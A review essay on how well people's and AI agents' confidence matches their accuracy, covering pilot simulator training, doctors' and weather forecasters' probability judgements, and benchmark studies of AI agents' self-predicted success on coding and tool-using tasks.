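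One of their examples is a simulator for practising air refuelling in the B-52 bomber, which had a moving platform, a detailed cockpit and what was then an advanced display. At first, every pilot received a fixed five or seven sessions. Pilots who did better in the simulator also did better in the air, but the practice seemed to help very little. The researcher Robert Nullmeyer then had each pilot continue until he could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without error. After that change, co-pilots training to command the aircraft needed 40% fewer flights to become proficient. The simulator was a useful test of skill even before the change, but its value for training depended on how instructors used it.

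The aircraft is the most realistic training environment, but it isn't always the best one. When the simulators at an Air Force base were out of service, some helicopter crews had to train entirely in the air. Crews who had also used simulators later needed 20 flight hours to qualify for combat, while those trained only in the aircraft needed 50 to 60. The aircraft-only crews were better at flying, but they had practised fewer of the procedures that most of the job depended on. The crews weren't randomly assigned, and the evidence comes partly from the opinions of training staff, so the exact difference in hours is uncertain.

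Despite such results, simulator buyers still rely heavily on pilots' opinions of the equipment, according to Stewart and colleagues. Many high-fidelity simulators had no built-in system for recording performance, so research on transfer tended to use cheaper devices that had one. Opinion was therefore the main evidence on the most expensive machines. Opinions also vary with experience. Instructors rated one low-cost helicopter trainer as less effective than the students learning on it did.

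### Emergencies that pilots expect

A test in a simulator that copies the aircraft perfectly can still be unrealistic if the pilots know what is about to happen. Real engine failures come without warning, but in a routine check, pilots know that an engine will probably fail and often know when. The fidelity of a test therefore depends on how predictable it is, as well as on the hardware.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) is a press account of an experiment by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. Their 2013 study came after several fatal crashes in which crews had not applied skills they learned in training. The researchers presented abnormal events to airline pilots in a simulator, both as they appear in training and in unexpected ways. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions. Their responses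 to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied much more between pilots.

Here, a more realistic test lowered accuracy even though the cockpit stayed the same. The cause is somewhat uncertain because the researchers didn't check how surprised the pilots were. An unfamiliar version of an emergency may be harder to recognise even for a pilot who expects trouble. Either way, a pilot's success in a rehearsed drill is a poor estimate of how well he would cope with the same failure on an ordinary flight.

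Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, tested whether less predictable training would help. According to Inside Science, they told one group of pilots which control problems they would face, while the other group had more varied scenarios and had to work out each problem as it happened. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a Delft University of Technology thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that 21 airline pilots took part, each with half an hour of flight time in training.

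Both groups then faced a surprise scenario. Pilots with unpredictable training used the throttle and managed their airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so the training seems to have helped specifically with unexpected events.

With about ten pilots in each group, only a very large difference was likely to reach statistical significance, and small experiments that do find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size. The training changed both unpredictability and variety, so it is unclear which of them helped. The surprise test also took place in a simulator shortly after training, whereas an airline pilot may go years between practising a failure and facing it in flight.

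Predictable training could make pilots overconfident. On the ecological account of confidence, people learn how sure to be from how often they have succeeded before. A pilot who has handled thirty announced engine failures has good reason to feel sure about handling another, but much less reason to feel sure about handling one that comes without warning. Examiners could also become overconfident in a crew if they judge its readiness by a check that the crew could predict. Neither experiment established whether pilots' confidence fell along with their performance, so overconfidence remains a prediction.

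### What pilots thought of their own flying

The F-16 pilots rated what they gained from training in the simulator, but not how likely they thought they were to win an engagement or avoid an enemy's missiles. On the workload questionnaire, they did rate their own performance, along with mental effort, time pressure and three other aspects of the task. Of the six, only frustration differed significantly between the groups, averaging 67 out of 100 on the touch screen and 48 in the real cockpit.

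Pilots who trained on the touch screen found it more annoying and thought less of it as a training device than pilots in the real cockpit did, but the two groups' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. This agrees with the measures of their sensor and radar skills. In the Volpe trials, the groups with and without motion mostly had similar views of how well they had flown. The few differences were often not quite significant and did not recur from one trial to the next.

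This is weak evidence, because a study with small groups can miss a moderate difference. It does suggest that people can think poorly of their equipment without misjudging their own performance on it. The medical students who trained on realistic mannequins sometimes rated their own abilities higher, but these pilots had much more experience with the task, and benchmark missions or repeated landings may have given them a clearer idea of their skill.

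None of these trials collected item-level confidence. They show a gap between pilots' belief in their training and its measured results, which is different from a change in calibration. The belief is about the simulator, and a pilot could be wrong about the value of a moving platform while knowing precisely how often he can land within the required limits.

Research on newer simulators has also concentrated on attitudes. *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (Somerville, Lynar and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic review of virtual reality in pilot training, in which fewer than 10% of the articles considered had the data needed for a meta-analysis. The rest had inadequate data or dealt with people's motivation and intention to use the technology. Among earlier experiments that measured learning, effects ranged from 1.67 standard deviations worse to 1.82 better.

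Somerville and colleagues tested 60 students on a flat-screen simulator before any training and another 46 after practice with a virtual-reality headset. The trained students stayed within the required flight limits for more of the time, by 0.95 standard deviations. Nobody practised on the flat screen alone, so the improvement could have come from about half an hour with the same controls rather than from the headset.

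Measuring pilots' calibration would be straightforward for routine tasks, because aviation already defines success precisely. In the trial by Zaal and colleagues, for example, pilots had to stay within five degrees of their heading and five knots of their target speed after an engine failed. Before each attempt, a researcher could ask pilots how likely they were to meet each limit, both with the simulator's motion on and with it off.

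Calibration is harder to measure for surprise events, because asking a pilot how well he would handle an engine failure warns him that one may be coming. Researchers could instead ask at the start of a session about many possible failures, only a few of which would occur. Or they could ask right after each event, before any feedback, whether he had stayed within the limits. The second method would be easier to run, but it would measure whether pilots recognise a poor performance rather than whether they can foresee one.

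## Confidence and accuracy observed in real clinical work and weather forecasting

No test can be more realistic than real work. If artificial tests cause miscalibration, doctors and forecasters should be well calibrated when they judge real cases. Some are, but some doctors are badly miscalibrated even about their own patients.

### Written cases as a baseline

In a 2013 experiment by Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 118 American general internists (specialists in adult medicine) diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case was presented in stages, from the patient's history to the results of definitive tests, and the doctors rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as they went along. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was only slightly lower on the harder cases, at 6.4 compared with 7.2. If a rating of 7.2 means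 72%, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. Higher confidence was also associated with fewer requests for further tests, so a confident mistake was less likely to be discovered.

The 58-point gap is a poor guide to ordinary practice because it comes from two cases that almost everyone got wrong, like the quiz question about whether New York or Rome is farther north. A doctor's usual patients would include few such cases. But the doctors were overconfident on the easier cases too, and studies of real patients can show whether doctors are also overconfident at work.

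### Pneumonia in an outpatient clinic

The best-known field study is *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981). Nine physicians examined 1,531 new patients and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia, and X-rays then showed who had it. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of experts' probabilities describes the estimates as much too high. When the physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% of those patients had it, according to a book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*.

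These were real patients, seen by their own doctors in the usual surroundings, so an artificial test can't explain the error. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* describes a survey of more than 550 clinicians, who also overestimated the risk of disease in written cases, including one of possible pneumonia. The sizes of the two groups' errors aren't comparable because the groups worked decades apart.

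The physicians' estimates may have reflected caution as well as belief. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and the NRC review suggests that this could push estimates upwards. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead thought that doctors might assume a patient had pneumonia until they could rule it out. If so, a stated 90% might partly mean that the doctor thought it unwise to ignore the possibility. A written test with no consequences might remove that pressure, in which case calibration would be worse in the more realistic setting.

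The physicians' estimates were far too high, but the physicians were sensitive to how much each symptom, or its absence, changed the chance of pneumonia. Their estimates could therefore have been useful for deciding whom to X-ray first.

### Diagnostic certainty and autopsies

Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, sorted intensive care patients who had died into three groups by how certain their doctors had been of the diagnosis. Autopsies revealed a fatal but potentially treatable error in 12 patients (9.5%). The rate varied only from 8.7% to 10.5% across the three groups, and Podbregar and colleagues concluded that the doctors' level of certainty could not predict the autopsy findings.

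Twelve errors are too few to support that conclusion. The percentages imply about 126 patients. If each group had 42 patients and four errors, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would be about 3% to 23%. Errors could have been several times more common in the least certain group without the study detecting it.

The patients were also an unusual sample. Autopsies were more common when the doctors had been uncertain, and among younger patients without chronic disease. Everyone in the study had died, and correctly diagnosed patients were more likely to recover and so be left out.

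This kind of selection can make a well-calibrated doctor look overconfident. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of each of 100 diagnoses and gets 90 right. The ten misdiagnosed patients fail to improve, so the hospital later finds out what they had, but it confirms the diagnosis for only 30 of the other 90. Of the 40 diagnoses that were checked, 30 were correct, so the doctor appears to be right 75% of the time and 15 points overconfident.

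### Forecasts of rain and of survival

Weather forecasts avoid this problem because everyone finds out whether it rained. US government forecasters have routinely given probabilities of rain since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. The NRC review reproduces their results for 17,514 forecasts made in Chicago, and the calibration curve is nearly perfect.

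Some doctors do almost as well as the rain forecasters. The NRC review covers several studies in which doctors made judgments about real patients, and the table compares their results with the rain forecasts.

| Judgement | Calibration |
|---|---|
| Rain in Chicago | Nearly perfect |
| Broken arm or leg | Nearly perfect |
| Survival in critical care, senior doctors | Very good |
| Survival in critical care, junior doctors | Estimates somewhat too low |
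| Skull fracture | Estimates too high throughout |
| Pneumonia in the outpatient clinic | Estimates much too high |

All these judgements came from real work, yet their calibration ranged from nearly perfect to very poor, so realism alone doesn't produce good calibration. It may still help, but none of these studies tested that by giving the same people an artificial version of the task.

In another study of intensive care, Winkler and Poses examined how well doctors at four levels of seniority predicted which patients would survive. All four groups were reasonably well calibrated, but the most experienced doctors did better overall because they were better at grouping together patients with similar chances. In this setting, experience seems to have improved that ability, called resolution, more than calibration.

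Doctors' survival predictions may be well calibrated partly because they are self-fulfilling. A doctor who expects a patient to die may treat that patient less aggressively, which makes death more likely. Weather forecasters can't influence the weather, so their record is stronger evidence that people can learn to state accurate probabilities.

### Good forecasters in an unfamiliar task

Forecasters are less well calibrated on some weather questions than on whether it will rain. In 1971 Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein asked forecasters to spread probabilities over fixed ranges of temperature and rainfall, up to five days ahead. According to the NRC review, the actual value fell outside their 98% ranges about 30% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. They were about as well calibrated as non-experts answering questions from an almanac.

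Calibration also depends on how people state their uncertainty. Murphy and Winkler asked some forecasters for temperature ranges with a given probability, such as 50%, of containing the day's maximum. They asked others for the probability that the maximum would fall within a range of fixed width. The first group was very well calibrated and the second rather poorly. In one set of 432 temperature forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 54% of the time.

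These experts were working in their own field with familiar information, so the differences are hard to attribute to realism. The calibration they had learned from forecasting rain seems to have been specific to one question and one way of answering it. Some of the gap in Staël von Holstein's study probably arose because forecasting five days ahead was difficult in 1971.

### Base rates and feedback

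In 2002 Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin compared the calibration of experts' judgements at work. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) summarises their findings. Experts overestimated the chance of events with a low base rate (those that occurred in few of the cases they saw) and underestimated the chance of common events. Their probabilities were too close to 0% and 100% when the available cues predicted the outcome poorly, and not extreme enough when the cues predicted it well.

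Koehler and colleagues explain this by assuming that people judge mainly from the details of the case in front of them. To be well calibrated, a doctor must also consider how common the disease is and how reliable such details usually are. Doctors who adjust too little for either can make any of the four errors, depending on the setting.

Base rates can have a large effect on the chance that a patient has a disease. Suppose a patient's symptoms are nine times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. If half of a clinic's patients had pneumonia, a patient with these symptoms would have a 90% chance of having it. If only 2% had it, the symptoms would raise the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, a chance of about 16%. A doctor who ignored the base rate and said 90% in the second clinic would be wrong by about as much as the physicians in the field study were.

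But Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that their physicians appeared to use base rates correctly, so caution about missing a serious illness may better explain their estimates. Misuse of base rates fits some of the other results more easily. Doctors overestimated the probability of skull fractures, which are probably rare among people with head injuries, and junior doctors underestimated survival in intensive care, where most patients survive.

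Weather forecasters seem to have overcome this tendency, and the NRC review lists several advantages that may explain why. They repeat the same task, have excellent information, soon learn the outcome and are rewarded for good performance. These advantages are similar to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition. By contrast, doctors in an outpatient clinic may never learn what happened to a patient who didn't come back.

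Incentives without such feedback don't seem to be enough for good calibration. Åstebro and Koehler studied professional analysts in Canada who evaluated inventions for a fee, rating each on 37 attributes before judging its commercial prospects. For 559 inventions, the researchers found out whether the product had reached the market. The analysts ranked the inventions well, but the chances implied by their judgements were too high and too extreme. They were trained, followed a structured procedure and could consult a large library of past reviews, but the library would improve their calibration only if it also recorded which products had succeeded.

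Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case due to go to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Lawyers find out how their cases end, but often long after making a prediction, and each case differs from the last. The lawyers in this study also chose their own goals, so some of the overconfidence may reflect ambitious targets rather than a poor grasp of the case.

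### What changes doctors' confidence without changing their accuracy

Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of confidence in medical diagnosis and found that clinicians were not well calibrated, regardless of experience. Most of the studies used written cases, so the review is weaker evidence about real work than its size suggests. It includes no studies from before 1991, which leaves out the pneumonia study. It also covers only diagnosis, and some of the best results from hospitals concern survival.

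The review's finding about experience also needs qualifying, because in some of the studies experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. Aiyer and colleagues propose that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of practice and the amount of information. This would explain why the experienced nurses in the York experiment were more confident than the students but no more accurate.

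Several features of real work that a simple test lacks can affect confidence without improving accuracy. In one study, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient information with no diagnostic value. In another, they were more confident when they received all the information at once than when they had to gather it themselves, as they usually would on a ward. A misleading patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians to the wrong diagnosis, while their confidence stayed fairly high.

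Other features of hospital work seem to reduce confidence. Clinicians were less sure of their diagnoses when other tasks interrupted them, when they had many patients and when they missed a colleague's handover. This lower confidence would be justified if interruptions cause more errors, but the researchers couldn't check because they didn't know the correct diagnoses. A realistic simulator with both irrelevant detail and frequent interruptions might leave average confidence unchanged, because their effects could cancel out even if each were substantial.

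### Trials of feedback

If feedback explains why forecasters are better calibrated than many doctors, it should improve calibration even on an artificial task. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 Dutch medical students who were about to start or had recently started work in hospitals. The students first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third received the correct diagnosis with an explanation. The 116 who completed the experiment then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback, rating their confidence from 0 to 10. The table converts these ratings to percentages.

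| Result on the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Told right or wrong | Diagnosis explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Mean confidence | 57.4% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Overconfidence score | +8.4 points | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
| R² | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues concluded that feedback improved calibration, which they measured using R². Their R² measures how closely average confidence tracked average accuracy across students. It therefore indicates whether the better students were also more confident, not whether a stated 70% meant a 70% chance of being right. The evidence of an improvement is also weak. With about 40 students in each group, a difference as large as that between the R² values of 0.05 and 0.19 would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

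The fall in overconfidence is larger, but better diagnosis could explain all of it. Feedback raised accuracy by 16 to 19 points and confidence by only about six. In the randomly sampled quiz sets that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, a rise in accuracy of that size went with eight to ten points less overconfidence. Here, overconfidence fell by 9.6 and 12.5 points. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students learned to judge their own answers or just made fewer mistakes.

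Feedback was less helpful for doctors training in general practice. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, gave 69 of these doctors 12 fairly difficult written cases. Half saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Accuracy was almost the same with feedback (43%) as without it (42%), so better diagnosis could not explain any improvement in calibration.

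Average overconfidence was 0.15 with feedback and 0.22 without it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference was not significant (P = 0.18), but the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 0.03 to a reduction of about 0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible. Kuhn and colleagues also grouped the doctors' nine-point confidence ratings into three levels before comparing them with accuracy, which could have hidden small changes.

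Feedback seems to have lowered the doctors' confidence mostly on the cases they diagnosed correctly. On those cases, their average confidence was 5.9 out of 9 with feedback and 6.5 without it. On cases they got wrong, it was 5.1 with feedback and 5.3 without it. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was about 0.8 points with feedback and 1.2 without it. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the doctors more cautious about every case. The comparison was exploratory, but it shows how average overconfidence can fall while confidence becomes less useful for deciding which diagnoses to check.

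The type of feedback may explain some of the difference between trials. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, asked people to make judgements about art history. Feedback on participants' overconfidence reduced it but didn't improve their resolution. Teaching them about art improved their resolution but made them more overconfident. Stone and Opel also describe a 1980 experiment in which people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and discussed a graph of their calibration with the researchers after each session. Their calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first session.

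A doctor who learns the correct diagnosis after each case gets only part of this information. To see that she is right in 70% of the cases she rates 90% certain, she would have to keep a record and add up the results herself. These experiments show that people can become better calibrated without any increase in realism, but not that the improvement would last or carry over to a hospital. Staal and colleagues tested their students immediately after the training.

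### Comparing tests with real work

Comparing a written test with a field study can't isolate the effect of realism, because too much else differs. The internists in the 2013 experiment diagnosed hand-picked cases with nothing at stake. The physicians in the pneumonia study judged whoever came to the clinic and had to consider the consequences of a mistake. A difference in calibration between the two groups could come from the cases, the doctors, the incentives or the question they answered.

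The field evidence may also overstate how well calibrated people are in general. Calibration is easiest to measure where the outcome of every case soon becomes clear, as with rain or survival in intensive care, and people in those settings also have the best chance of learning from their mistakes. Calibration may be worse in work where nobody reliably finds out who was right, but such work rarely appears in the data.

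A hospital could make a fairer comparison by asking doctors to predict an outcome that it will record for every patient, such as transfer to intensive care within two days. Researchers could later give other doctors from the same hospital written descriptions of the same patients, with the information available at the time. Both groups' predictions could then be checked against the same outcomes. For diagnosis, Aiyer and colleagues recommend using actors trained to present a particular illness, whom clinicians treat as they would real patients. The correct diagnosis is then known for every case, though actors can't reproduce most physical signs of disease.

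## How well AI agents predict their own success, from single questions to long tasks with tools

AI agents are in some ways easier to study than doctors or pilots. An agent can attempt the same task again with no memory of its first attempt, and in coding work automatic tests show whether it succeeded. Researchers have found that agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do. It is much less clear whether realism affects this overconfidence, because more realistic tasks also tend to be longer and harder.

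### How researchers ask

On single questions, the best recent models are about as well calibrated as a person. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.069. The study's only human tester got 70.5% right, with a calibration error of 0.053. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, got 58% right, with a calibration error of 0.169.

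In a longer task, researchers can ask for a probability of success before the agent starts, while it works or after it finishes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did all three in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* For short tasks, they showed the model a programming problem, told it not to solve the problem yet and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, so they could have solved the task before giving a probability. To prevent this, the researchers switched the hidden reasoning off. For long tasks, they asked after every action and again when the agent submitted its work.

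Asking an agent for probability estimates so often makes a test less like ordinary work. In the instructions for the long tasks, the researchers told the agent that they were judging its estimates and not its success. To avoid interrupting the agent, Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model for estimates. This copy could read files but not run code.

### Short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python problems, each requiring a single answer. Every model overestimated its success rate, including the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

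A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model could decline any job, and it could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. Half of the jobs were problems all the models had solved before, and half were problems they had all failed.

Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and began to profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling the two kinds of job apart, so its profit came from being more cautious. Feedback had a similar effect on the trainee doctors in the study by Kuhn and colleagues, whose confidence fell without becoming more informative.

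The models usually accepted a job when their stated probability of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. This is good evidence that stated confidence is related to how models act, and that correcting it could improve their decisions.

### Long tasks in real code

For the long tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, and allowed each agent 70 actions per problem. Only some of the ten models made better predictions as they learned more about each problem, which was less improvement than the researchers had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

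The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on problems they went on to solve, so at first their estimates became more informative. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail, and late in the work their estimates were less informative than at the beginning.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. The table gives the average predicted chance of success at each stage.

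| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, with instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' confidence fell during the work, but by about as much on the problems they solved as on those they failed. By the three-quarter mark, the average gap had narrowed for all three models, and Claude's estimates had become too low. But the estimates from GPT and Claude were almost useless for deciding which attempts to stop, with AUROCs barely above chance (0.53 and 0.52). Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64.

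Confidence jumped once the reviewing agent saw a finished solution. In one case, an agent that had only read the problem estimated a 45% chance of success because an exact setting would be hard to find. The agent that reviewed the completed code found it plausible and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

Confidence fell during the work in Kaddour's study but rose in Barkan's. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. An observer may also mistake unfinished work for failing work. The problems and most of the models were different too, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

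Kaddour and colleagues suggest that agents judge their chances of success better before a task than after it. The table shows the AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals where reported.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

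All three models estimated their success slightly better before starting the work, but three independent comparisons would all favor the same stage by chance a quarter of the time. The intervals are too wide to show which stage is best. None of the estimates separates success from failure well.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after doing the work. This method fits a smooth curve that converts stated probabilities into success rates. It reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of correction can't improve the AUROC.

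The original estimates contain so little information that the corrected ones must nearly all lie close to 35%, the model's overall success rate. Predicting 35% every time would do almost as well as the corrected estimates, with a Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the agent's own estimates (lower is better). The error would also probably be higher than 0.01 on new problems. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts near 35% would typically miss the success rate on 100 new problems by about four points by chance.

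Asking the reviewer to look for bugs worked partly the same way. For GPT, it lowered confidence by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so rescaling could have done the same. For Claude, it lowered confidence by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests the reviewer found some real faults, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

A correction only works where the gap between confidence and accuracy stays about the same. If a company fitted a correction curve on SWE-bench Pro and then used the agent on easier jobs with a 70% success rate, the corrected estimates would be about 35 points too low. In *Blind Spots* (2026), however, the gap was fairly stable when three models predicted their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, Tmax-9B by 22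 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Subtracting each model's gap on the easier set from its estimates on the harder set would therefore have removed most of its overconfidence there.

Developers can also train an agent to give better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for giving probabilities at each step that matched whether it eventually completed the task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, its estimates identified which tasks it was likely to fail from the first step, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

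Hathidara also found that AUROC can overstate how well an agent predicts its own success. A simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments, and in two of them it did better than the trained agent's confidence. An estimate can thus look informative just because failed attempts tend to run longer.

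Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, trained a question-answering agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Its calibration error on one test fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under this rule, an agent with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly receives at most 0.09 on average, so attempting hard questions adds little reward. A different reward, which was always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5% but reduced calibration error only to 0.30.

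Some of the information missing from a model's stated confidence may still be present in its internal activity. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026) tested three models in three environments. In all nine combinations, methods using the model's internal activity predicted success better than methods using its output probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes a system that checks an agent's whole record of work for warning signs, such as sudden changes in confidence. It was the best calibrated of the methods compared on a benchmark outside its training data, which is some evidence that a correction can carry over to new tasks.

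### Newer models

Calibration seems to have improved more than resolution, the ability to tell successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, the latest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate their confidence after finishing tasks. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, especially Claude models. Recent models also had better resolution on simulated customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and files, where some of the newest did worse than older models.

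Part of the overconfidence in such studies comes from mistakes in the tests, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, calibration improved more than almost any other measure.

Very hard tasks still produce large gaps between predicted and actual success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), a model predicted its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its estimates were still somewhat higher for the conjectures it settled, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled about 5% of the conjectures to which it gave less than a 70% chance and three of the eight to which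 it gave between 80% and 89%. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to plan how many the model would solve.

Another November study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), had models accept or reject coding work.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.58 |
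| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.51 |

Fable 5 accepted nearly everything and GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half, but neither could distinguish good work from bad much better than chance. The last column converts the yes-or-no verdicts to AUROC, with half credit for ties. Astra let through much less wrong work mainly because it was stricter, so that rate alone would overstate its ability to tell good work from bad. These verdicts aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether either model was well calibrated.

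### Search engines and code

Tools make an agent's task more like real work, and different tools seem to affect its confidence differently. Xuan and colleagues compared web search with a code interpreter, a program that runs the agent's code and returns the result. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, first without a tool, then with instructions for using one, and finally after training it to use the tool.

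Xuan and colleagues mainly measured the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions. This rose with search and fell with code, and they concluded that search causes severe overconfidence while code can reduce it. But calibration also depends on how often the model is wrong, and tools change that too. The last column of the table estimates the overall gap as confidence in wrong answers minus accuracy, assuming that the model was about equally confident when it was right. Each cell gives the figures for no tool, instructions only and training, in that order.

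| Test and tool | Correct | Confidence when wrong | Estimated overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 16%, 34%, 43% | 88%, 90%, 95% | 72, 56, 52 points |
| HotpotQA, search | 19%, 22%, 27% | 86%, 91%, 97% | 67, 69, 69 points |
| AIME 2024, code | 12%, 4%, 18% | 97%, 92%, 87% | 85, 87, 69 points |
| AIME 2025, code | 16%, 6%, 20% | 97%, 90%, 88% | 81, 85, 68 points |
| MATH-500, code | 63%, 49%, 77% | 97%, 91%, 89% | 34, 43, 12 points |

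The estimates for the trained model are within about three points of the calibration errors Xuan and colleagues report, so the assumption seems reasonable.

On this measure, search reduced overconfidence by about 20 points on Natural Questions and hardly changed it on HotpotQA. Code increased overconfidence when the model only had instructions, because its accuracy fell more than its confidence. Code reduced overconfidence only after training, when the model was also more accurate. The original conclusion still matters to someone trying to catch mistakes, because the model was more confident in its wrong answers after a search. But saying that search made the model's calibration worse overall would be misleading.

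Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns results, even if they are irrelevant. The agent may then treat finding results as evidence that its answer is right. Oskamp's readers similarly grew more confident with each extra chapter of a man's life, but did not judge him any more accurately.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were factual, the code problems were mathematical, and the training methods also differed. To separate the effects, researchers would have to give an agent both tools on the same problems, or hide the code interpreter's error messages.

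Being able to run code also isn't enough to keep agents well calibrated. The agents in Barkan's long tasks could run code throughout, but most stayed about as overconfident as they began or got worse. A program can run without errors and still fail the tests that determine success. Feedback probably improves calibration only to the extent that it shows whether the agent is succeeding at the task.

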